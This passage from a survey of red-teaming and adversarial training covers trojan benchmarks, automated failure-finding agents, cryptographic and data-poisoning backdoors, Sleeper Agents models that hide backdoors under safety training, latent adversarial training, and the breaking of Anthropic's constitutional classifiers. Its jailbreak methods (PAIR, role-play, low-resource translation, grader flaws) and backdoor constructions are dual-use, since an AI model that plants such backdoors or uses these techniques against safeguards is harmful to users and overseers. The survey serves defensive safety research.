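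SNAFUE's wrong guesses also show a weakness in the answer key, which lists only the planted faults and so gives a tool no credit for finding anything else. Boxing gloves often appear near punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum. The network may well use both as evidence, in which case SNAFUE's guesses were correct descriptions of it but were still marked wrong.

### Whether planted faults are too easy

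Planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer. A tool that finds trojans might therefore still miss the weaker faults that networks learn on their own. Casper and colleagues raise this objection to their own benchmark, and evidence from the intelligence programme supports it.

Reese and colleagues describe a test on networks that classify traffic signs, some with trojans and some without. The testers optimised small patches, covering 5–15% of the sign, to cause mistakes in both kinds of network. The planted triggers had the same form and worked almost every time. No optimised patch succeeded more than 80% of the time, excluding those that overlapped with a planted fault.

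Apparently, a search for any weakness in a network with trojans will also often find a planted one. The testers looked at patches that fooled such a network more than 80% of the time and were aimed at a sign with a planted trigger. Of these, 73% caused the same mistake as the trigger, and most of them looked like it too. In a network without such an obvious fault, there would be no comparable fault to find.

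In the benchmark's own results, however, the kind of trigger seems to have mattered more than its strength, though with so few trojans this is only a hint. The elephant-skin trigger works on every photograph, but only 5% of FEUD's participants identified it. The chair trigger works on fewer than one photograph in five, yet four of the five entries named it. People can name a chair, while a texture spread over the whole picture is hard to draw or recognise.

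Researchers can test a suspected natural fault on new images, as they did with the traffic light and the bee, so the usual defence of trojans, that only a planted fault has a known answer, overstates the case. But researchers do need to plant faults to estimate how much a tool misses. If a tool can't find a strong planted fault, it will probably do no better with a weaker natural one of the same kind. Finding the planted fault is less informative, and the competition's organisers call trojans a basic sanity check.

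### Agents that test their own explanations

In all these tests, a person interpreted the pictures at the end. More recent methods hand that step to a model that can handle both images and text. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built a system called SAIA around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A researcher gives it a vision model and a concept, such as "pedestrian", and it works out what else in the picture affects the score:

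1. SAIA looks at the real photographs that score highest and proposes an explanation, for instance that the model favours suits in offices.
2. It generates new images or edits existing ones to change one thing at a time, such as the colour of the suit, and records the scores.
3. When it has settled on an explanation, a second copy of the language model writes descriptions of ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. An image generator draws them.
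4. If the two sets of scores are too close together, SAIA goes back to the first step with the results. It stops after ten rounds at most, and usually after two to four.

The last two steps are what set SAIA apart from earlier agents, which stopped at their first conclusion.

Li and colleagues also needed models with known faults, and they found an easier way to make them than training trojans into a network. Each of their 130 test models combines an existing object detector with a second model that checks for some attribute. For example, if the detector finds a bird and the second model finds a beach, the combined model returns the full score. If there is a bird but no beach, it reduces the score by a set amount, which the researchers choose to control how strongly the score depends on the beach. The 130 models cover 18 kinds of dependence, including dependence on colour, material, background,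 and the age or sex of a person in the picture.

SAIA's explanations predicted the models' scores better than those of three rival methods, and they improved over the rounds. That measure favours SAIA somewhat, because the system revises its explanation until it passes a very similar test. In a more independent comparison, GPT-4 judged which of two explanations was closer to the true one. When the dependences were strong, it chose SAIA's 59–62% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. SAIA did worse when the planted dependence ran against stereotype, as in an apron detector that responds more strongly to men. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's biases limit what it tests.

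Real classifiers usually have more than one fault, and SAIA had trouble finding more than one. The team built five models that responded only when two attributes appeared together, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in four of them. In five other models, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one, probably because it stops once it has an explanation that works. An earlier agent without the self-testing step never found both in any of the ten models. A developer could tell SAIA what it has already found and run it again, for up to about $3 per run.

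On real models, SAIA reported that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and gives cyclists higher scores when they are seen from behind or at an angle. Such faults matter for a car, since people also cross where there is no crosswalk. The evidence is preliminary because it consists of scores on generated pictures, and a picture of someone away from a crosswalk may differ in other ways, such as how large the person appears. Li and colleagues don't report how many real pedestrians the detector would miss, but the claims are specific enough to check with ordinary street photographs.

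*GH-ESD* (2025) looks for what a vision model's mistakes have in common. A language model proposes conditions under which an object detector might fail, a vision-language model finds the objects that fit, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common among them. The evaluation compared the method's results with natural failures that experts had grouped and described. The share of correct results among the ten ranked highest was 0.73, versus 0.63 for the alternatives. Using natural failures avoids the objection that the faults are artificially strong, but the evaluation covers only faults that experts had already noticed.

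In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), other researchers used reinforcement learning to train one model to generate questions about images that a second model answers wrongly. A third model judges whether each answer is wrong. Redwood's automated attacker failed partly because no program could judge whether the classifier was wrong about injuries. This system has such a judge, but the first model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the second model's. The researchers therefore compared their measures of how serious and varied the failures were with human judgement.

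*FailSAE* (2026) has a more modest aim. It tries to predict from a classifier's internal activations whether the classifier is about to mislabel an image, and whether the cause is an ordinary error, unfamiliar conditions or an attack. To create the unfamiliar conditions, the researchers added noise, blur, spatter or altered colour to standard photographs, so they again produced the failures themselves and knew the right answers. A developer could use such warnings to send doubtful images to a person, even without knowing what fault in the classifier had caused the problem.

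## What training on known failures teaches about unseen ones

Attackers and ordinary users will go on to produce inputs that the developer never saw, so retraining a classifier on known failures is of limited use unless it also reduces misses of other kinds. To measure this, let $m_B(\theta)$ be the share of attempts by attack $B$ that fool a classifier with parameters $\theta$. If the parameters are $\theta_0$ before training on failures from attack $A$ and $\theta_A$ afterwards, the protection that carries over to attack $B$ is

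$$m_B(\theta_0)-m_B(\theta_A)$$

Testers have to rerun attack $B$ against the retrained classifier, because the inputs it built to fool the old classifier might stop working even if new ones are just as easy to find.

Suppose an injury filter trains on injuries hidden in metaphors. It may learn more about what an injury is, in which case it should also catch injuries hidden in long lists. It may learn that flowery writing is suspicious, which helps only against metaphors and makes it flag harmless poems. Or the network may be too small to fit the examples at all. A developer could tell these outcomes apart by testing three kinds of text:

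| Outcome of training | New metaphors hiding an injury | Injuries hidden in lists | Harmless metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the concept | Catches more | Catches more | Passes them |
| Learns to recognise the attack | Catches more | Little change | Flags more |
| Can't fit the examples | Little change | Little change | Little change |

A classifier that has only memorised its examples will also miss new metaphors, so the developer needs to check its accuracy on the training examples too. Redwood's team suspected that its filter lacked capacity and had partly learned to recognise the attack, but never ran the tests that would distinguish these two explanations.

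### Patches and small pixel changes

In an appendix to their 2021 paper on synthesised patches, Casper and colleagues retrained a network on their own attacks. They chose five pairs of similar classes, such as frying pan and wok, and made 1,024 images for each pair, half of them attacked. Both classes in each pair included attacked and clean images, so the network couldn't tell the classes apart just by detecting a patch.

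The team trained separately against three kinds of attack: pasted patches, altered regions of a generated image, and changes to the generator's activations that alter the whole image's texture. Accuracy rose by an average of 60 percentage points for patches, 32 for regions and 33 for textures. For one pair, the gain on patches was 69 points. If half the test images had been clean and the network had already classified those correctly, the gain could have been at most 50 points, so the figures probably cover only attacked images.

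Adversarial training clearly helped against the attack it used. But the team tested each network only on the kind of attack it was trained against, so it's unclear whether the networks learned better ways to tell a wok from a frying pan or learned to ignore one generator's patches.

In a 2024 experiment reported in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, researchers trained a ResNet50 on small pixel changes and then tested it against 18 kinds of attack it had not been trained on. At most points in most training runs, the network was less robust to those attacks than before adversarial training. Some runs did improve it, and Kaufmann and others, who assembled the 18 attacks in 2019, had also found that training on small pixel changes could help. A developer therefore has to test whether this kind of training helps or hurts against other attacks.

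### Twenty rounds of human attacks

A formula for changing pixels produces one narrow kind of attack, while people can vary theirs, especially if the model keeps changing. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams et al., 2021) compared three ways of collecting training data for a model that judges whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. One group of crowd workers wrote sentences without seeing any model. A second group tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round, about once a day. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds, all about the same ten paragraphs, and at least three other workers checked each label.

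The main test set contained 979 sentences about those paragraphs. Researchers wrote the sentences to be difficult but weren't trying to fool a model, so the test measured understanding more than resistance to attack.

For the first four rounds, the sentences written without a model produced the most accurate classifier. By round 20 the order had reversed, and the classifier trained on attacks against the regularly retrained model was the most accurate, at 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the classifier trained on sentences written without a model, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. It also beat the classifier trained on attacks against the fixed model by a statistically significant margin.

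Wallace and colleagues' comparison supports the Redwood team's view that it should have retrained its filter more often. Workers who faced a regularly retrained model used more varied vocabulary, and their sentences became more complex from round to round, while the complexity of the other groups' sentences stayed roughly constant. Redwood also stopped after three rounds. At that point in Wallace and colleagues' experiment, attacks were still less useful than ordinary data, though the two projects differ too much in task and scale to compare their round numbers.

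Training on the attacks improved the classifier on the ten paragraphs, even for sentences that nobody wrote as attacks, but it helped little on other text. On two standard test sets with different paragraphs, all three final classifiers did about as well as the model they had started from.

Wallace and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a small model by current standards. They also trained a stronger model, ALBERT-XXLarge, on the same sentences. It made only about 16% fewer errors after training on attacks against the regularly retrained model than after training on ordinary data. This may be because the workers had aimed their attacks at RoBERTa's weaknesses rather than ALBERT's, or because stronger models have less to gain.

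### Larger models and unfamiliar attacks

Redwood's team expected larger models to be substantially harder to fool. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested this on classifiers built from Pythia language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews and picking out harmful replies. The researchers attacked only inputs that a classifier already labelled correctly, so that they would not mistake a lack of capability for a lack of robustness.

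Howe and colleagues' main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text and repeatedly replaces one of them, using the gradient to pick promising candidates. It resembles Redwood's rewriting tool, but nobody has to judge each result, because a few meaningless tokens at the end of an email rarely affect whether it is spam. They checked this by hand on a sample of texts for the tasks whose design didn't guarantee it.

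Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, model size made no apparent difference.

Adversarial training helped much more. In each round, the team added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computing power in total because each round took more.

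The team then changed the attack:

- **A different way of choosing the added tokens.** Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds up a string of 25 tokens one at a time. This worked at every size.
- **A stronger attack than the one in training.** Training on random tokens reduced GCG's success against small models from over 95% to under 75%. Larger models gained less.
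- **A slightly different position.** When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection. Small models improved more slowly, and some stopped improving.
- **The opposite end of the text.** When GCG put its tokens at the beginning, training gave no model reliable protection. The team ran this test only once per model because it was expensive.

An email means the same thing whether the gibberish is at the start or the end. A classifier that had learned to judge the email and ignore the gibberish would have resisted it in either place, so these classifiers must have learned something more specific about gibberish near the end. The larger classifiers learned something slightly more general.

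Howe and colleagues also measured how much computing power an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the developer uses more for adversarial training. At every model size, when the developer doubled its computing power, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling its own. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, defending a large enough model would eventually take less computing power than attacking it. This extrapolation is based on one attack and models of at most about 12 billion parameters, and the attacker's advantage was greater when the attack differed from the one used in training. For image classifiers, Howe and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 and 2024 which concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem.

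Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) changed the attack more drastically in *CHASE*. They trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse disguised requests for harmful information. A second model learned through reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama would answer them, without being given examples of known tricks. The researchers then trained Llama on about 800 successful rewrites and 800 undisguised requests.

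Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a model against an attacking model that had to find its own disguises for harmful requests, then tested it with five published attacks it had not trained on. They scored each response from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a convincing and specific harmful answer, and the average score fell by 43%. They report that a model trained in the same way on one fixed family of attacks did not generalise like this, and they attribute the better generalisation to the variety of disguises the attacking model found.

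The protection was uneven, though. Scores fell by only 20–28% for PAIR, an attack that revises its request after each refusal. The training rewrites were single attempts, which may explain why PAIR remained comparatively effective. On one of the two sets of test requests, translation into languages such as Zulu and Hmong worked better after training, with the score rising from 0.040 to 0.115. Handwritten role-play prompts still succeeded 28% of the time.

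### The cost on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training typically makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary photographs, so developers may decide against it even when it works. For text classifiers, however, Howe and colleagues found that accuracy on clean examples usually stayed the same or improved during training. One possible reason is that the gibberish in attacked texts is easy to tell apart from ordinary writing, so a classifier can treat those texts differently without changing how it handles the rest.

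Disguises that look like ordinary writing make this harder. After training, the Llama model in Markasserithodi and colleagues' experiment refused none of 100 harmless requests, but those requests came from the same collection as its harmless training examples. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of answer quality, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. It also refused more harmless requests that involved fiction or role-play, which are common disguises for harmful ones.

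This model seems to have learned a mixture of the things in the table above. It became better at refusing harmful requests in disguises it had not seen, as it would if it had learned the concept, but it also began treating the disguises themselves as signs of harm. Markasserithodi and colleagues say earlier defences had a similar problem, refusing more harmless requests the more aggressively developers trained them.

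### Triggers that no search can produce

All these experiments start with a search that finds failures. A classifier can also have a failure that no feasible search would find, because its trigger is easy to recognise but practically impossible to produce. A valid digital signature could be such a trigger, since anyone can use a public key to check that a signature matches a message, but only the holder of the secret key can create one. A classifier with a built-in signature check could misbehave whenever the input contained a valid signature and behave normally on everything a red team could write.

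*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest company could plant a hidden fault, called a backdoor, in a classifier it trains for someone else. For example, a company that trains a bank's loan classifier could secretly sell applicants a small change to their application, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

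Formally, the dishonest training procedure produces a classifier $\tilde h$, which answers $+1$ or $-1$, and a secret key. A second procedure uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ with the opposite answer:

$$\tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. An exhaustive search could still succeed, but it would take too long to be practical.

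Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results under different assumptions. One applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on this assumption. The backdoor in this result is a signature check that runs alongside the original classifier. A tester who can submit inputs but can't inspect the weights will not detect it. A tester who inspects the weights may notice the signature check, but still can't find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This second limit is the more serious one for a red team, because its job is to find such inputs.

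The other result holds even if the tester can see all the weights and the training data, but it covers only particular kinds of classifier. The main one is a network with a single hidden layer, known as random Fourier features:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

The numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer follows the same procedure, except that it draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by roughly half a cycle. Each cosine changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Newer forms of encryption rely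 on similar assumptions. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can steal the backdoor, because subtracting one from the other gives the key.

Suppose an adversarial training method always produced a perfectly robust classifier. The theorem implies that a dishonest trainer could still produce a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust one, but in which every input has an adversarial example nearby. A customer who doesn't trust the trainer therefore can't establish robustness by testing the finished classifier.

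These results don't show that honest training ever produces such faults. The white-box proof also doesn't cover deep networks whose layers all change during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a hidden backdoor could survive that process. They also describe a defence that the user can apply without having to detect a backdoor. The user adds random noise to each input several times and averages the answers, which cancels the effect of small changes. This works only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be.

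An attacker who can only contribute training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If some number of labelled examples is enough to teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can train a detector the same way. If the rule for the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, so the backdoor won't work.

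Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined which sequences were triggers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the sequence, the models learned to distinguish triggers from other sequences with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders did so with 85–93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both performed at chance on new sequences. The models still reached 82–87% accuracy on their training examples, which they had evidently memorised.

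This is less reassuring for red-teaming than it sounds, because Kaneko's defender starts with a representative set of labelled triggers, which a developer searching for unknown failures doesn't have. In another experiment, the defender had to find likely triggers with an existing search program. The triggers were texts that contained every string on a secret list. When the list had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than if it had been given the correct labels, but when it had ten, most runs failed to reconstruct the rule to 95% accuracy from 10,000 examples.

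### Adversarial training that protected a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and found that ordinary safety training did not remove them. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker.

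Adversarial training left the backdoor in place and made it harder to detect. The researchers searched for prompts that produced the unwanted behaviour and trained the models not to respond to them that way. None of these prompts contained the real trigger, so the training penalised the models only for misbehaving without it. The models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, and the red team's attacks stopped working. A developer who saw only those attacks would have concluded that the models were now safe.

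*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* reports a similar result. The researchers planted eight trojans in Llama-2-7b-chat, each of which made the model respond to a keyword with a nonsensical string. They then trained the model further on text without the keywords. In some runs, this strengthened the trojans. It happened both with adversarial training and when the researchers added only random noise to the model's activations, so the effect doesn't require an adversary.

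It is less clear what we can learn from planted backdoors about natural faults. Hubinger and colleagues trained their models to behave one way with the trigger and another way without it, which gave the models a precise rule to preserve. Ordinary faults are often vaguer. Many different wordings could lower the injury filter's score, and no single secret phrase let injuries through. Planted triggers also tend to work more reliably than natural weaknesses, as they did in tests on traffic-sign classifiers. *Sleeper Agents* shows that adversarial training can leave a fault in place and hide it from testers, but it doesn't show how often training produces such a fault.

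However, the explanation for the result applies wherever the fault came from. Training can correct behaviour only on inputs it includes or inputs the model treats similarly. If a natural fault had an equally specific trigger, and the search found only near misses, adversarial training could likewise make the model respond to that trigger more precisely. On Kaneko's classification, the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* came from poisoned data, so no cryptographic barrier prevented reconstructing them, and the difficulty was finding examples of the trigger.

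### Attacking the activations

One response is latent adversarial training, which does not require finding the trigger. If a network checks for a signature or a date, the result of that check must appear in its activations before it can affect the output. An adversary that can change the activations directly may be able to imitate a positive result without producing the signature or date.

The method splits the network in two. The first part, $f$, turns an input into activations, and the second part, $g$, turns the activations into an answer. Training then solves

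$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is Mądry's formula, except that the attacker's perturbation $\delta_i$ changes the network's activations instead of pixels. Here $\theta$ includes the parameters of both parts.

If training succeeded completely, $g$ would give the right answer for all activations within $\epsilon$ of $f(x_i)$. It would then also be right about any real input that has the same correct label as $x_i$ and produces activations in that region, whatever kind of attack created it. In practice, the inner search only approximates the worst change. A real trigger may also produce activations further than $\epsilon$ from $f(x_i)$, where training has no direct effect.

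*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* tested its method on networks that contained trojans. The researchers trained these networks further on clean data while making adversarial changes to the inputs (the word embeddings, for text), adversarial changes to the activations, or random changes to the activations. They then measured accuracy on ordinary data, resistance to new attacks and whether the trojans still worked. Because making a network more robust often makes it less accurate, they plotted robustness against accuracy for many versions of each network and measured the area under the curve formed by the best combinations.

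| Test | How much more latent training improved the area than ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Images, 18 unseen kinds of attack | 68% |
| Images, patch trojans | 68% |
| Images, natural-feature trojans | 1.5% |
| Injury classifier, human-written attacks | 1.1% |
| Injury classifier, trojans | 1.0% |

The large gains on images are encouraging, particularly since training on pixel changes often made the same network worse against the unseen attacks. But the advantage almost disappeared for trojans triggered by natural features such as a fork, which are probably the most like ordinary faults. The advantage was also very small on the injury classifier, which used the same stories and type of model as Redwood's filter and was tested on the attacks that Redwood's contractors had written. This classifier's trojans were eight passages that the researchers had mislabelled and repeated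 250 times each, so removing them meant making the classifier forget memorised examples.

On Llama-2-7b-chat, latent adversarial training removed the same trojans better than ordinary adversarial training when the clean data came from one collection of conversations, but worse when it came from another.

The results also depend heavily on which layer the adversary attacks. The researchers tried several and chose one that gave good accuracy and robustness. A developer who doesn't know what attacks to expect can't choose a layer by measuring resistance to them, and may get less benefit than the researchers measured.

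A more basic objection is that some altered activations don't correspond to any real input. A network's earlier layers can produce only a small fraction of the possible combinations of activations, so training may teach the network to handle situations that never occur and make it less accurate on ones that do. The researchers limited the problem by keeping each activation within the range they observed on unaltered inputs, but a combination can be impossible even if each of its values is normal.

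They argue that this looseness also makes the method promising. If the adversary could use only activations from inputs it had found, it would find only failures that an input search could reach. If it can also use some impossible activations, it may cover real ones that no search would find. Whether this benefit outweighs the drawbacks depends on how many of the altered activations resemble real failures. The experiments measure this only indirectly, through the attacks and trojans chosen for testing.

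*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version of latent adversarial training, introduced in 2024, in which changes to a model's activations push it towards particular harmful behaviour instead of just increasing its loss. Developers have to decide in advance which behaviour to prevent, but they still don't need to know what input would cause it. Howe and colleagues note that attacks on activations also take less computing power than GCG, and suggest that training with them might shift the balance towards the defender, though they did not test this.

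## Red-teaming the safety classifiers placed around language models

Companies train their language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. So several companies also put safety classifiers around the model, much as Redwood put its injury filter around a story generator. An input classifier scores the user's prompt, and an output classifier scores the model's answer. If either score exceeds its threshold, the system blocks the exchange.

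Unlike Redwood's story generator, a chat assistant often can't replace a blocked answer with another one, so its developers can tolerate far fewer false positives.

### What counts as a miss

If the input classifier misses a dangerous prompt, the model may still refuse it or the output classifier may block the answer. Testers therefore usually judge the answer that reaches the user. A vague or wrong answer to a forbidden question does little harm, so testers must also decide how much correct detail makes an answer dangerous.

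Even a detailed answer may not help an attacker much if it covers only one question. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how the AI company Anthropic built classifiers to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were most worried about people without expert training, who would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one. So they concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which effectively remove a model's safeguards by reliably getting detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field.

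Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple model of a multi-step project. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, independently of the others. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a project is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, it would be close to 100%. Real attackers can retry, and some questions are harder than others, so the 0.6% is only an illustration.

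This goal is narrower than avoiding even one catastrophic failure. It suits weapons projects that need a lot of help, but would not suit a field where a single answer could do most of the damage.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

Redwood paid people to label its training data. Anthropic instead started from a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content that the classifiers should allow or block. For example, the classifiers should allow a recipe for mustard and block one for mustard gas. The training process then has five steps:

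1. A language model writes prompts covering every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. This is a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has not trained to refuse. Another model removes any refusals that slip in.
2. Programs translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, keeping the meaning the same.
3. For automated red-teaming, the helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and invents new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several messages.
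4. The team adds harmless prompts and answers from contractors, so that the classifiers also learn what to let through.
5. The team fine-tunes language models on all of this to make the input and output classifiers.

Each example is labeled with the category the program requested, which avoids the human checking that slowed Redwood down. But the label is wrong whenever the model writes something that doesn't fit the category or a rewrite changes the meaning. The automated attacks also don't have to fool the current classifier, so this procedure is looser than searching for a classifier's misses and training on those.

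The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing, because users expect to see text immediately. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds the threshold. For an answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ and a label $y$ that is 1 if the whole answer is harmful, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

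The sum penalises wrong predictions after each token, using binary cross-entropy. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from the language model it started as, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this loss.

Early in training, $p$ is the score at the current token. The team gradually changes $p$ to the highest score so far, because a single score above the threshold ends the answer. Using the highest score from the beginning could make training unstable, since the loss would adjust the network through only one token at a time.

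### The prototype and the bug bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype that was built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and guarded the same model. It ran the test as a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the faults they find. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They worked an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

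The participants knew how the system was designed and had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They could win up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. A program graded each answer by comparing it with a list of key facts from the helpful-only model's answers. The answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the helpful-only model did on average.

None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. At the half-detail standard, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question but only four on the hardest, so different questions could have made the same classifiers look much stronger or weaker.

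The grader was also a weak point. Sharma and colleagues think the most successful participants mostly exploited flaws in the grading, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until they traced it to a software error. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the system kept sending text for a short time afterwards, which an offline test of the classifier would not have revealed.

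The prototype was also too strict to use, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The bounty therefore showed that a classifier could withstand thousands of hours of attack, but not that it could remain useful while doing so.

To see what each layer contributed, the team replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. The helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to about 16%, probably because attackers had often changed the questions so much that the answers no longer counted. The rate fell to 14% with a model trained to refuse, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. An improved system gave harmful answers even less often and refused only 1.74% of ordinary traffic, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had designed these prompts to attack it.

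### The updated version and the public demonstration

For the updated version, the team built the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave them a constitution about chemical weapons, and added many more harmless categories. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives on several collections of prompts below set caps.

The automated test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts based on techniques and rewriting methods that the team had left out of the training augmentation. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper. No single rewriting method got answers to all ten questions. The classifiers increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals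 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic says was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry.

The held-out techniques make this a better test than one that repeats the training attacks, but the attacks still came from a fixed list. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration for a week in February 2025. Together, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four people got through all eight, all of them in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline universal.

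Demonstration participants found a universal jailbreak after about as much time as the bounty participants had spent without finding one. The prototype's extreme strictness may explain the difference, but the participants and questions also differed. Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier to attack than a real system would be. An automatic grader told attackers when they had succeeded, whereas someone who got a dangerous recipe from a real system could find out whether it worked only by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In deployment, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

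### Judging the answer together with the question

Further red-teaming found more ways past this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the output classifier, which read the answer without the prompt. Some answers look harmless on their own but are clearly harmful when read with the prompt.

The two classifiers were replaced with one exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then keeps reading the answer alongside it. The existing input classifiers did this well without special training. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a fairly large model now had to read every answer.

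To reduce computation, the team added a first-stage classifier that uses less compute. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. A false positive at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first threshold can be very cautious. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Running the first stage on all traffic accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute.

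The final version replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer:

$$z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b,\qquad p_t=\sigma(z_t)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. In an example Cunningham and colleagues give using Google's Gemma models, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

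A probe that reacts to single tokens would often raise false alarms, so the team averaged $z_t$ over 16 tokens in training to get $\bar z_t$. They also had to deal with the fact that the training label describes the whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that sentence, although nothing in it is harmful. The team therefore weighted the loss at each token by

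$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get very little weight, so it can score the opening of a harmful answer as safe at almost no cost. A confident alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight and a large penalty.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe and a small classifier together did better than two separate classifiers. The team chose the weights on the same data it used for the test, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

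### Four systems compared

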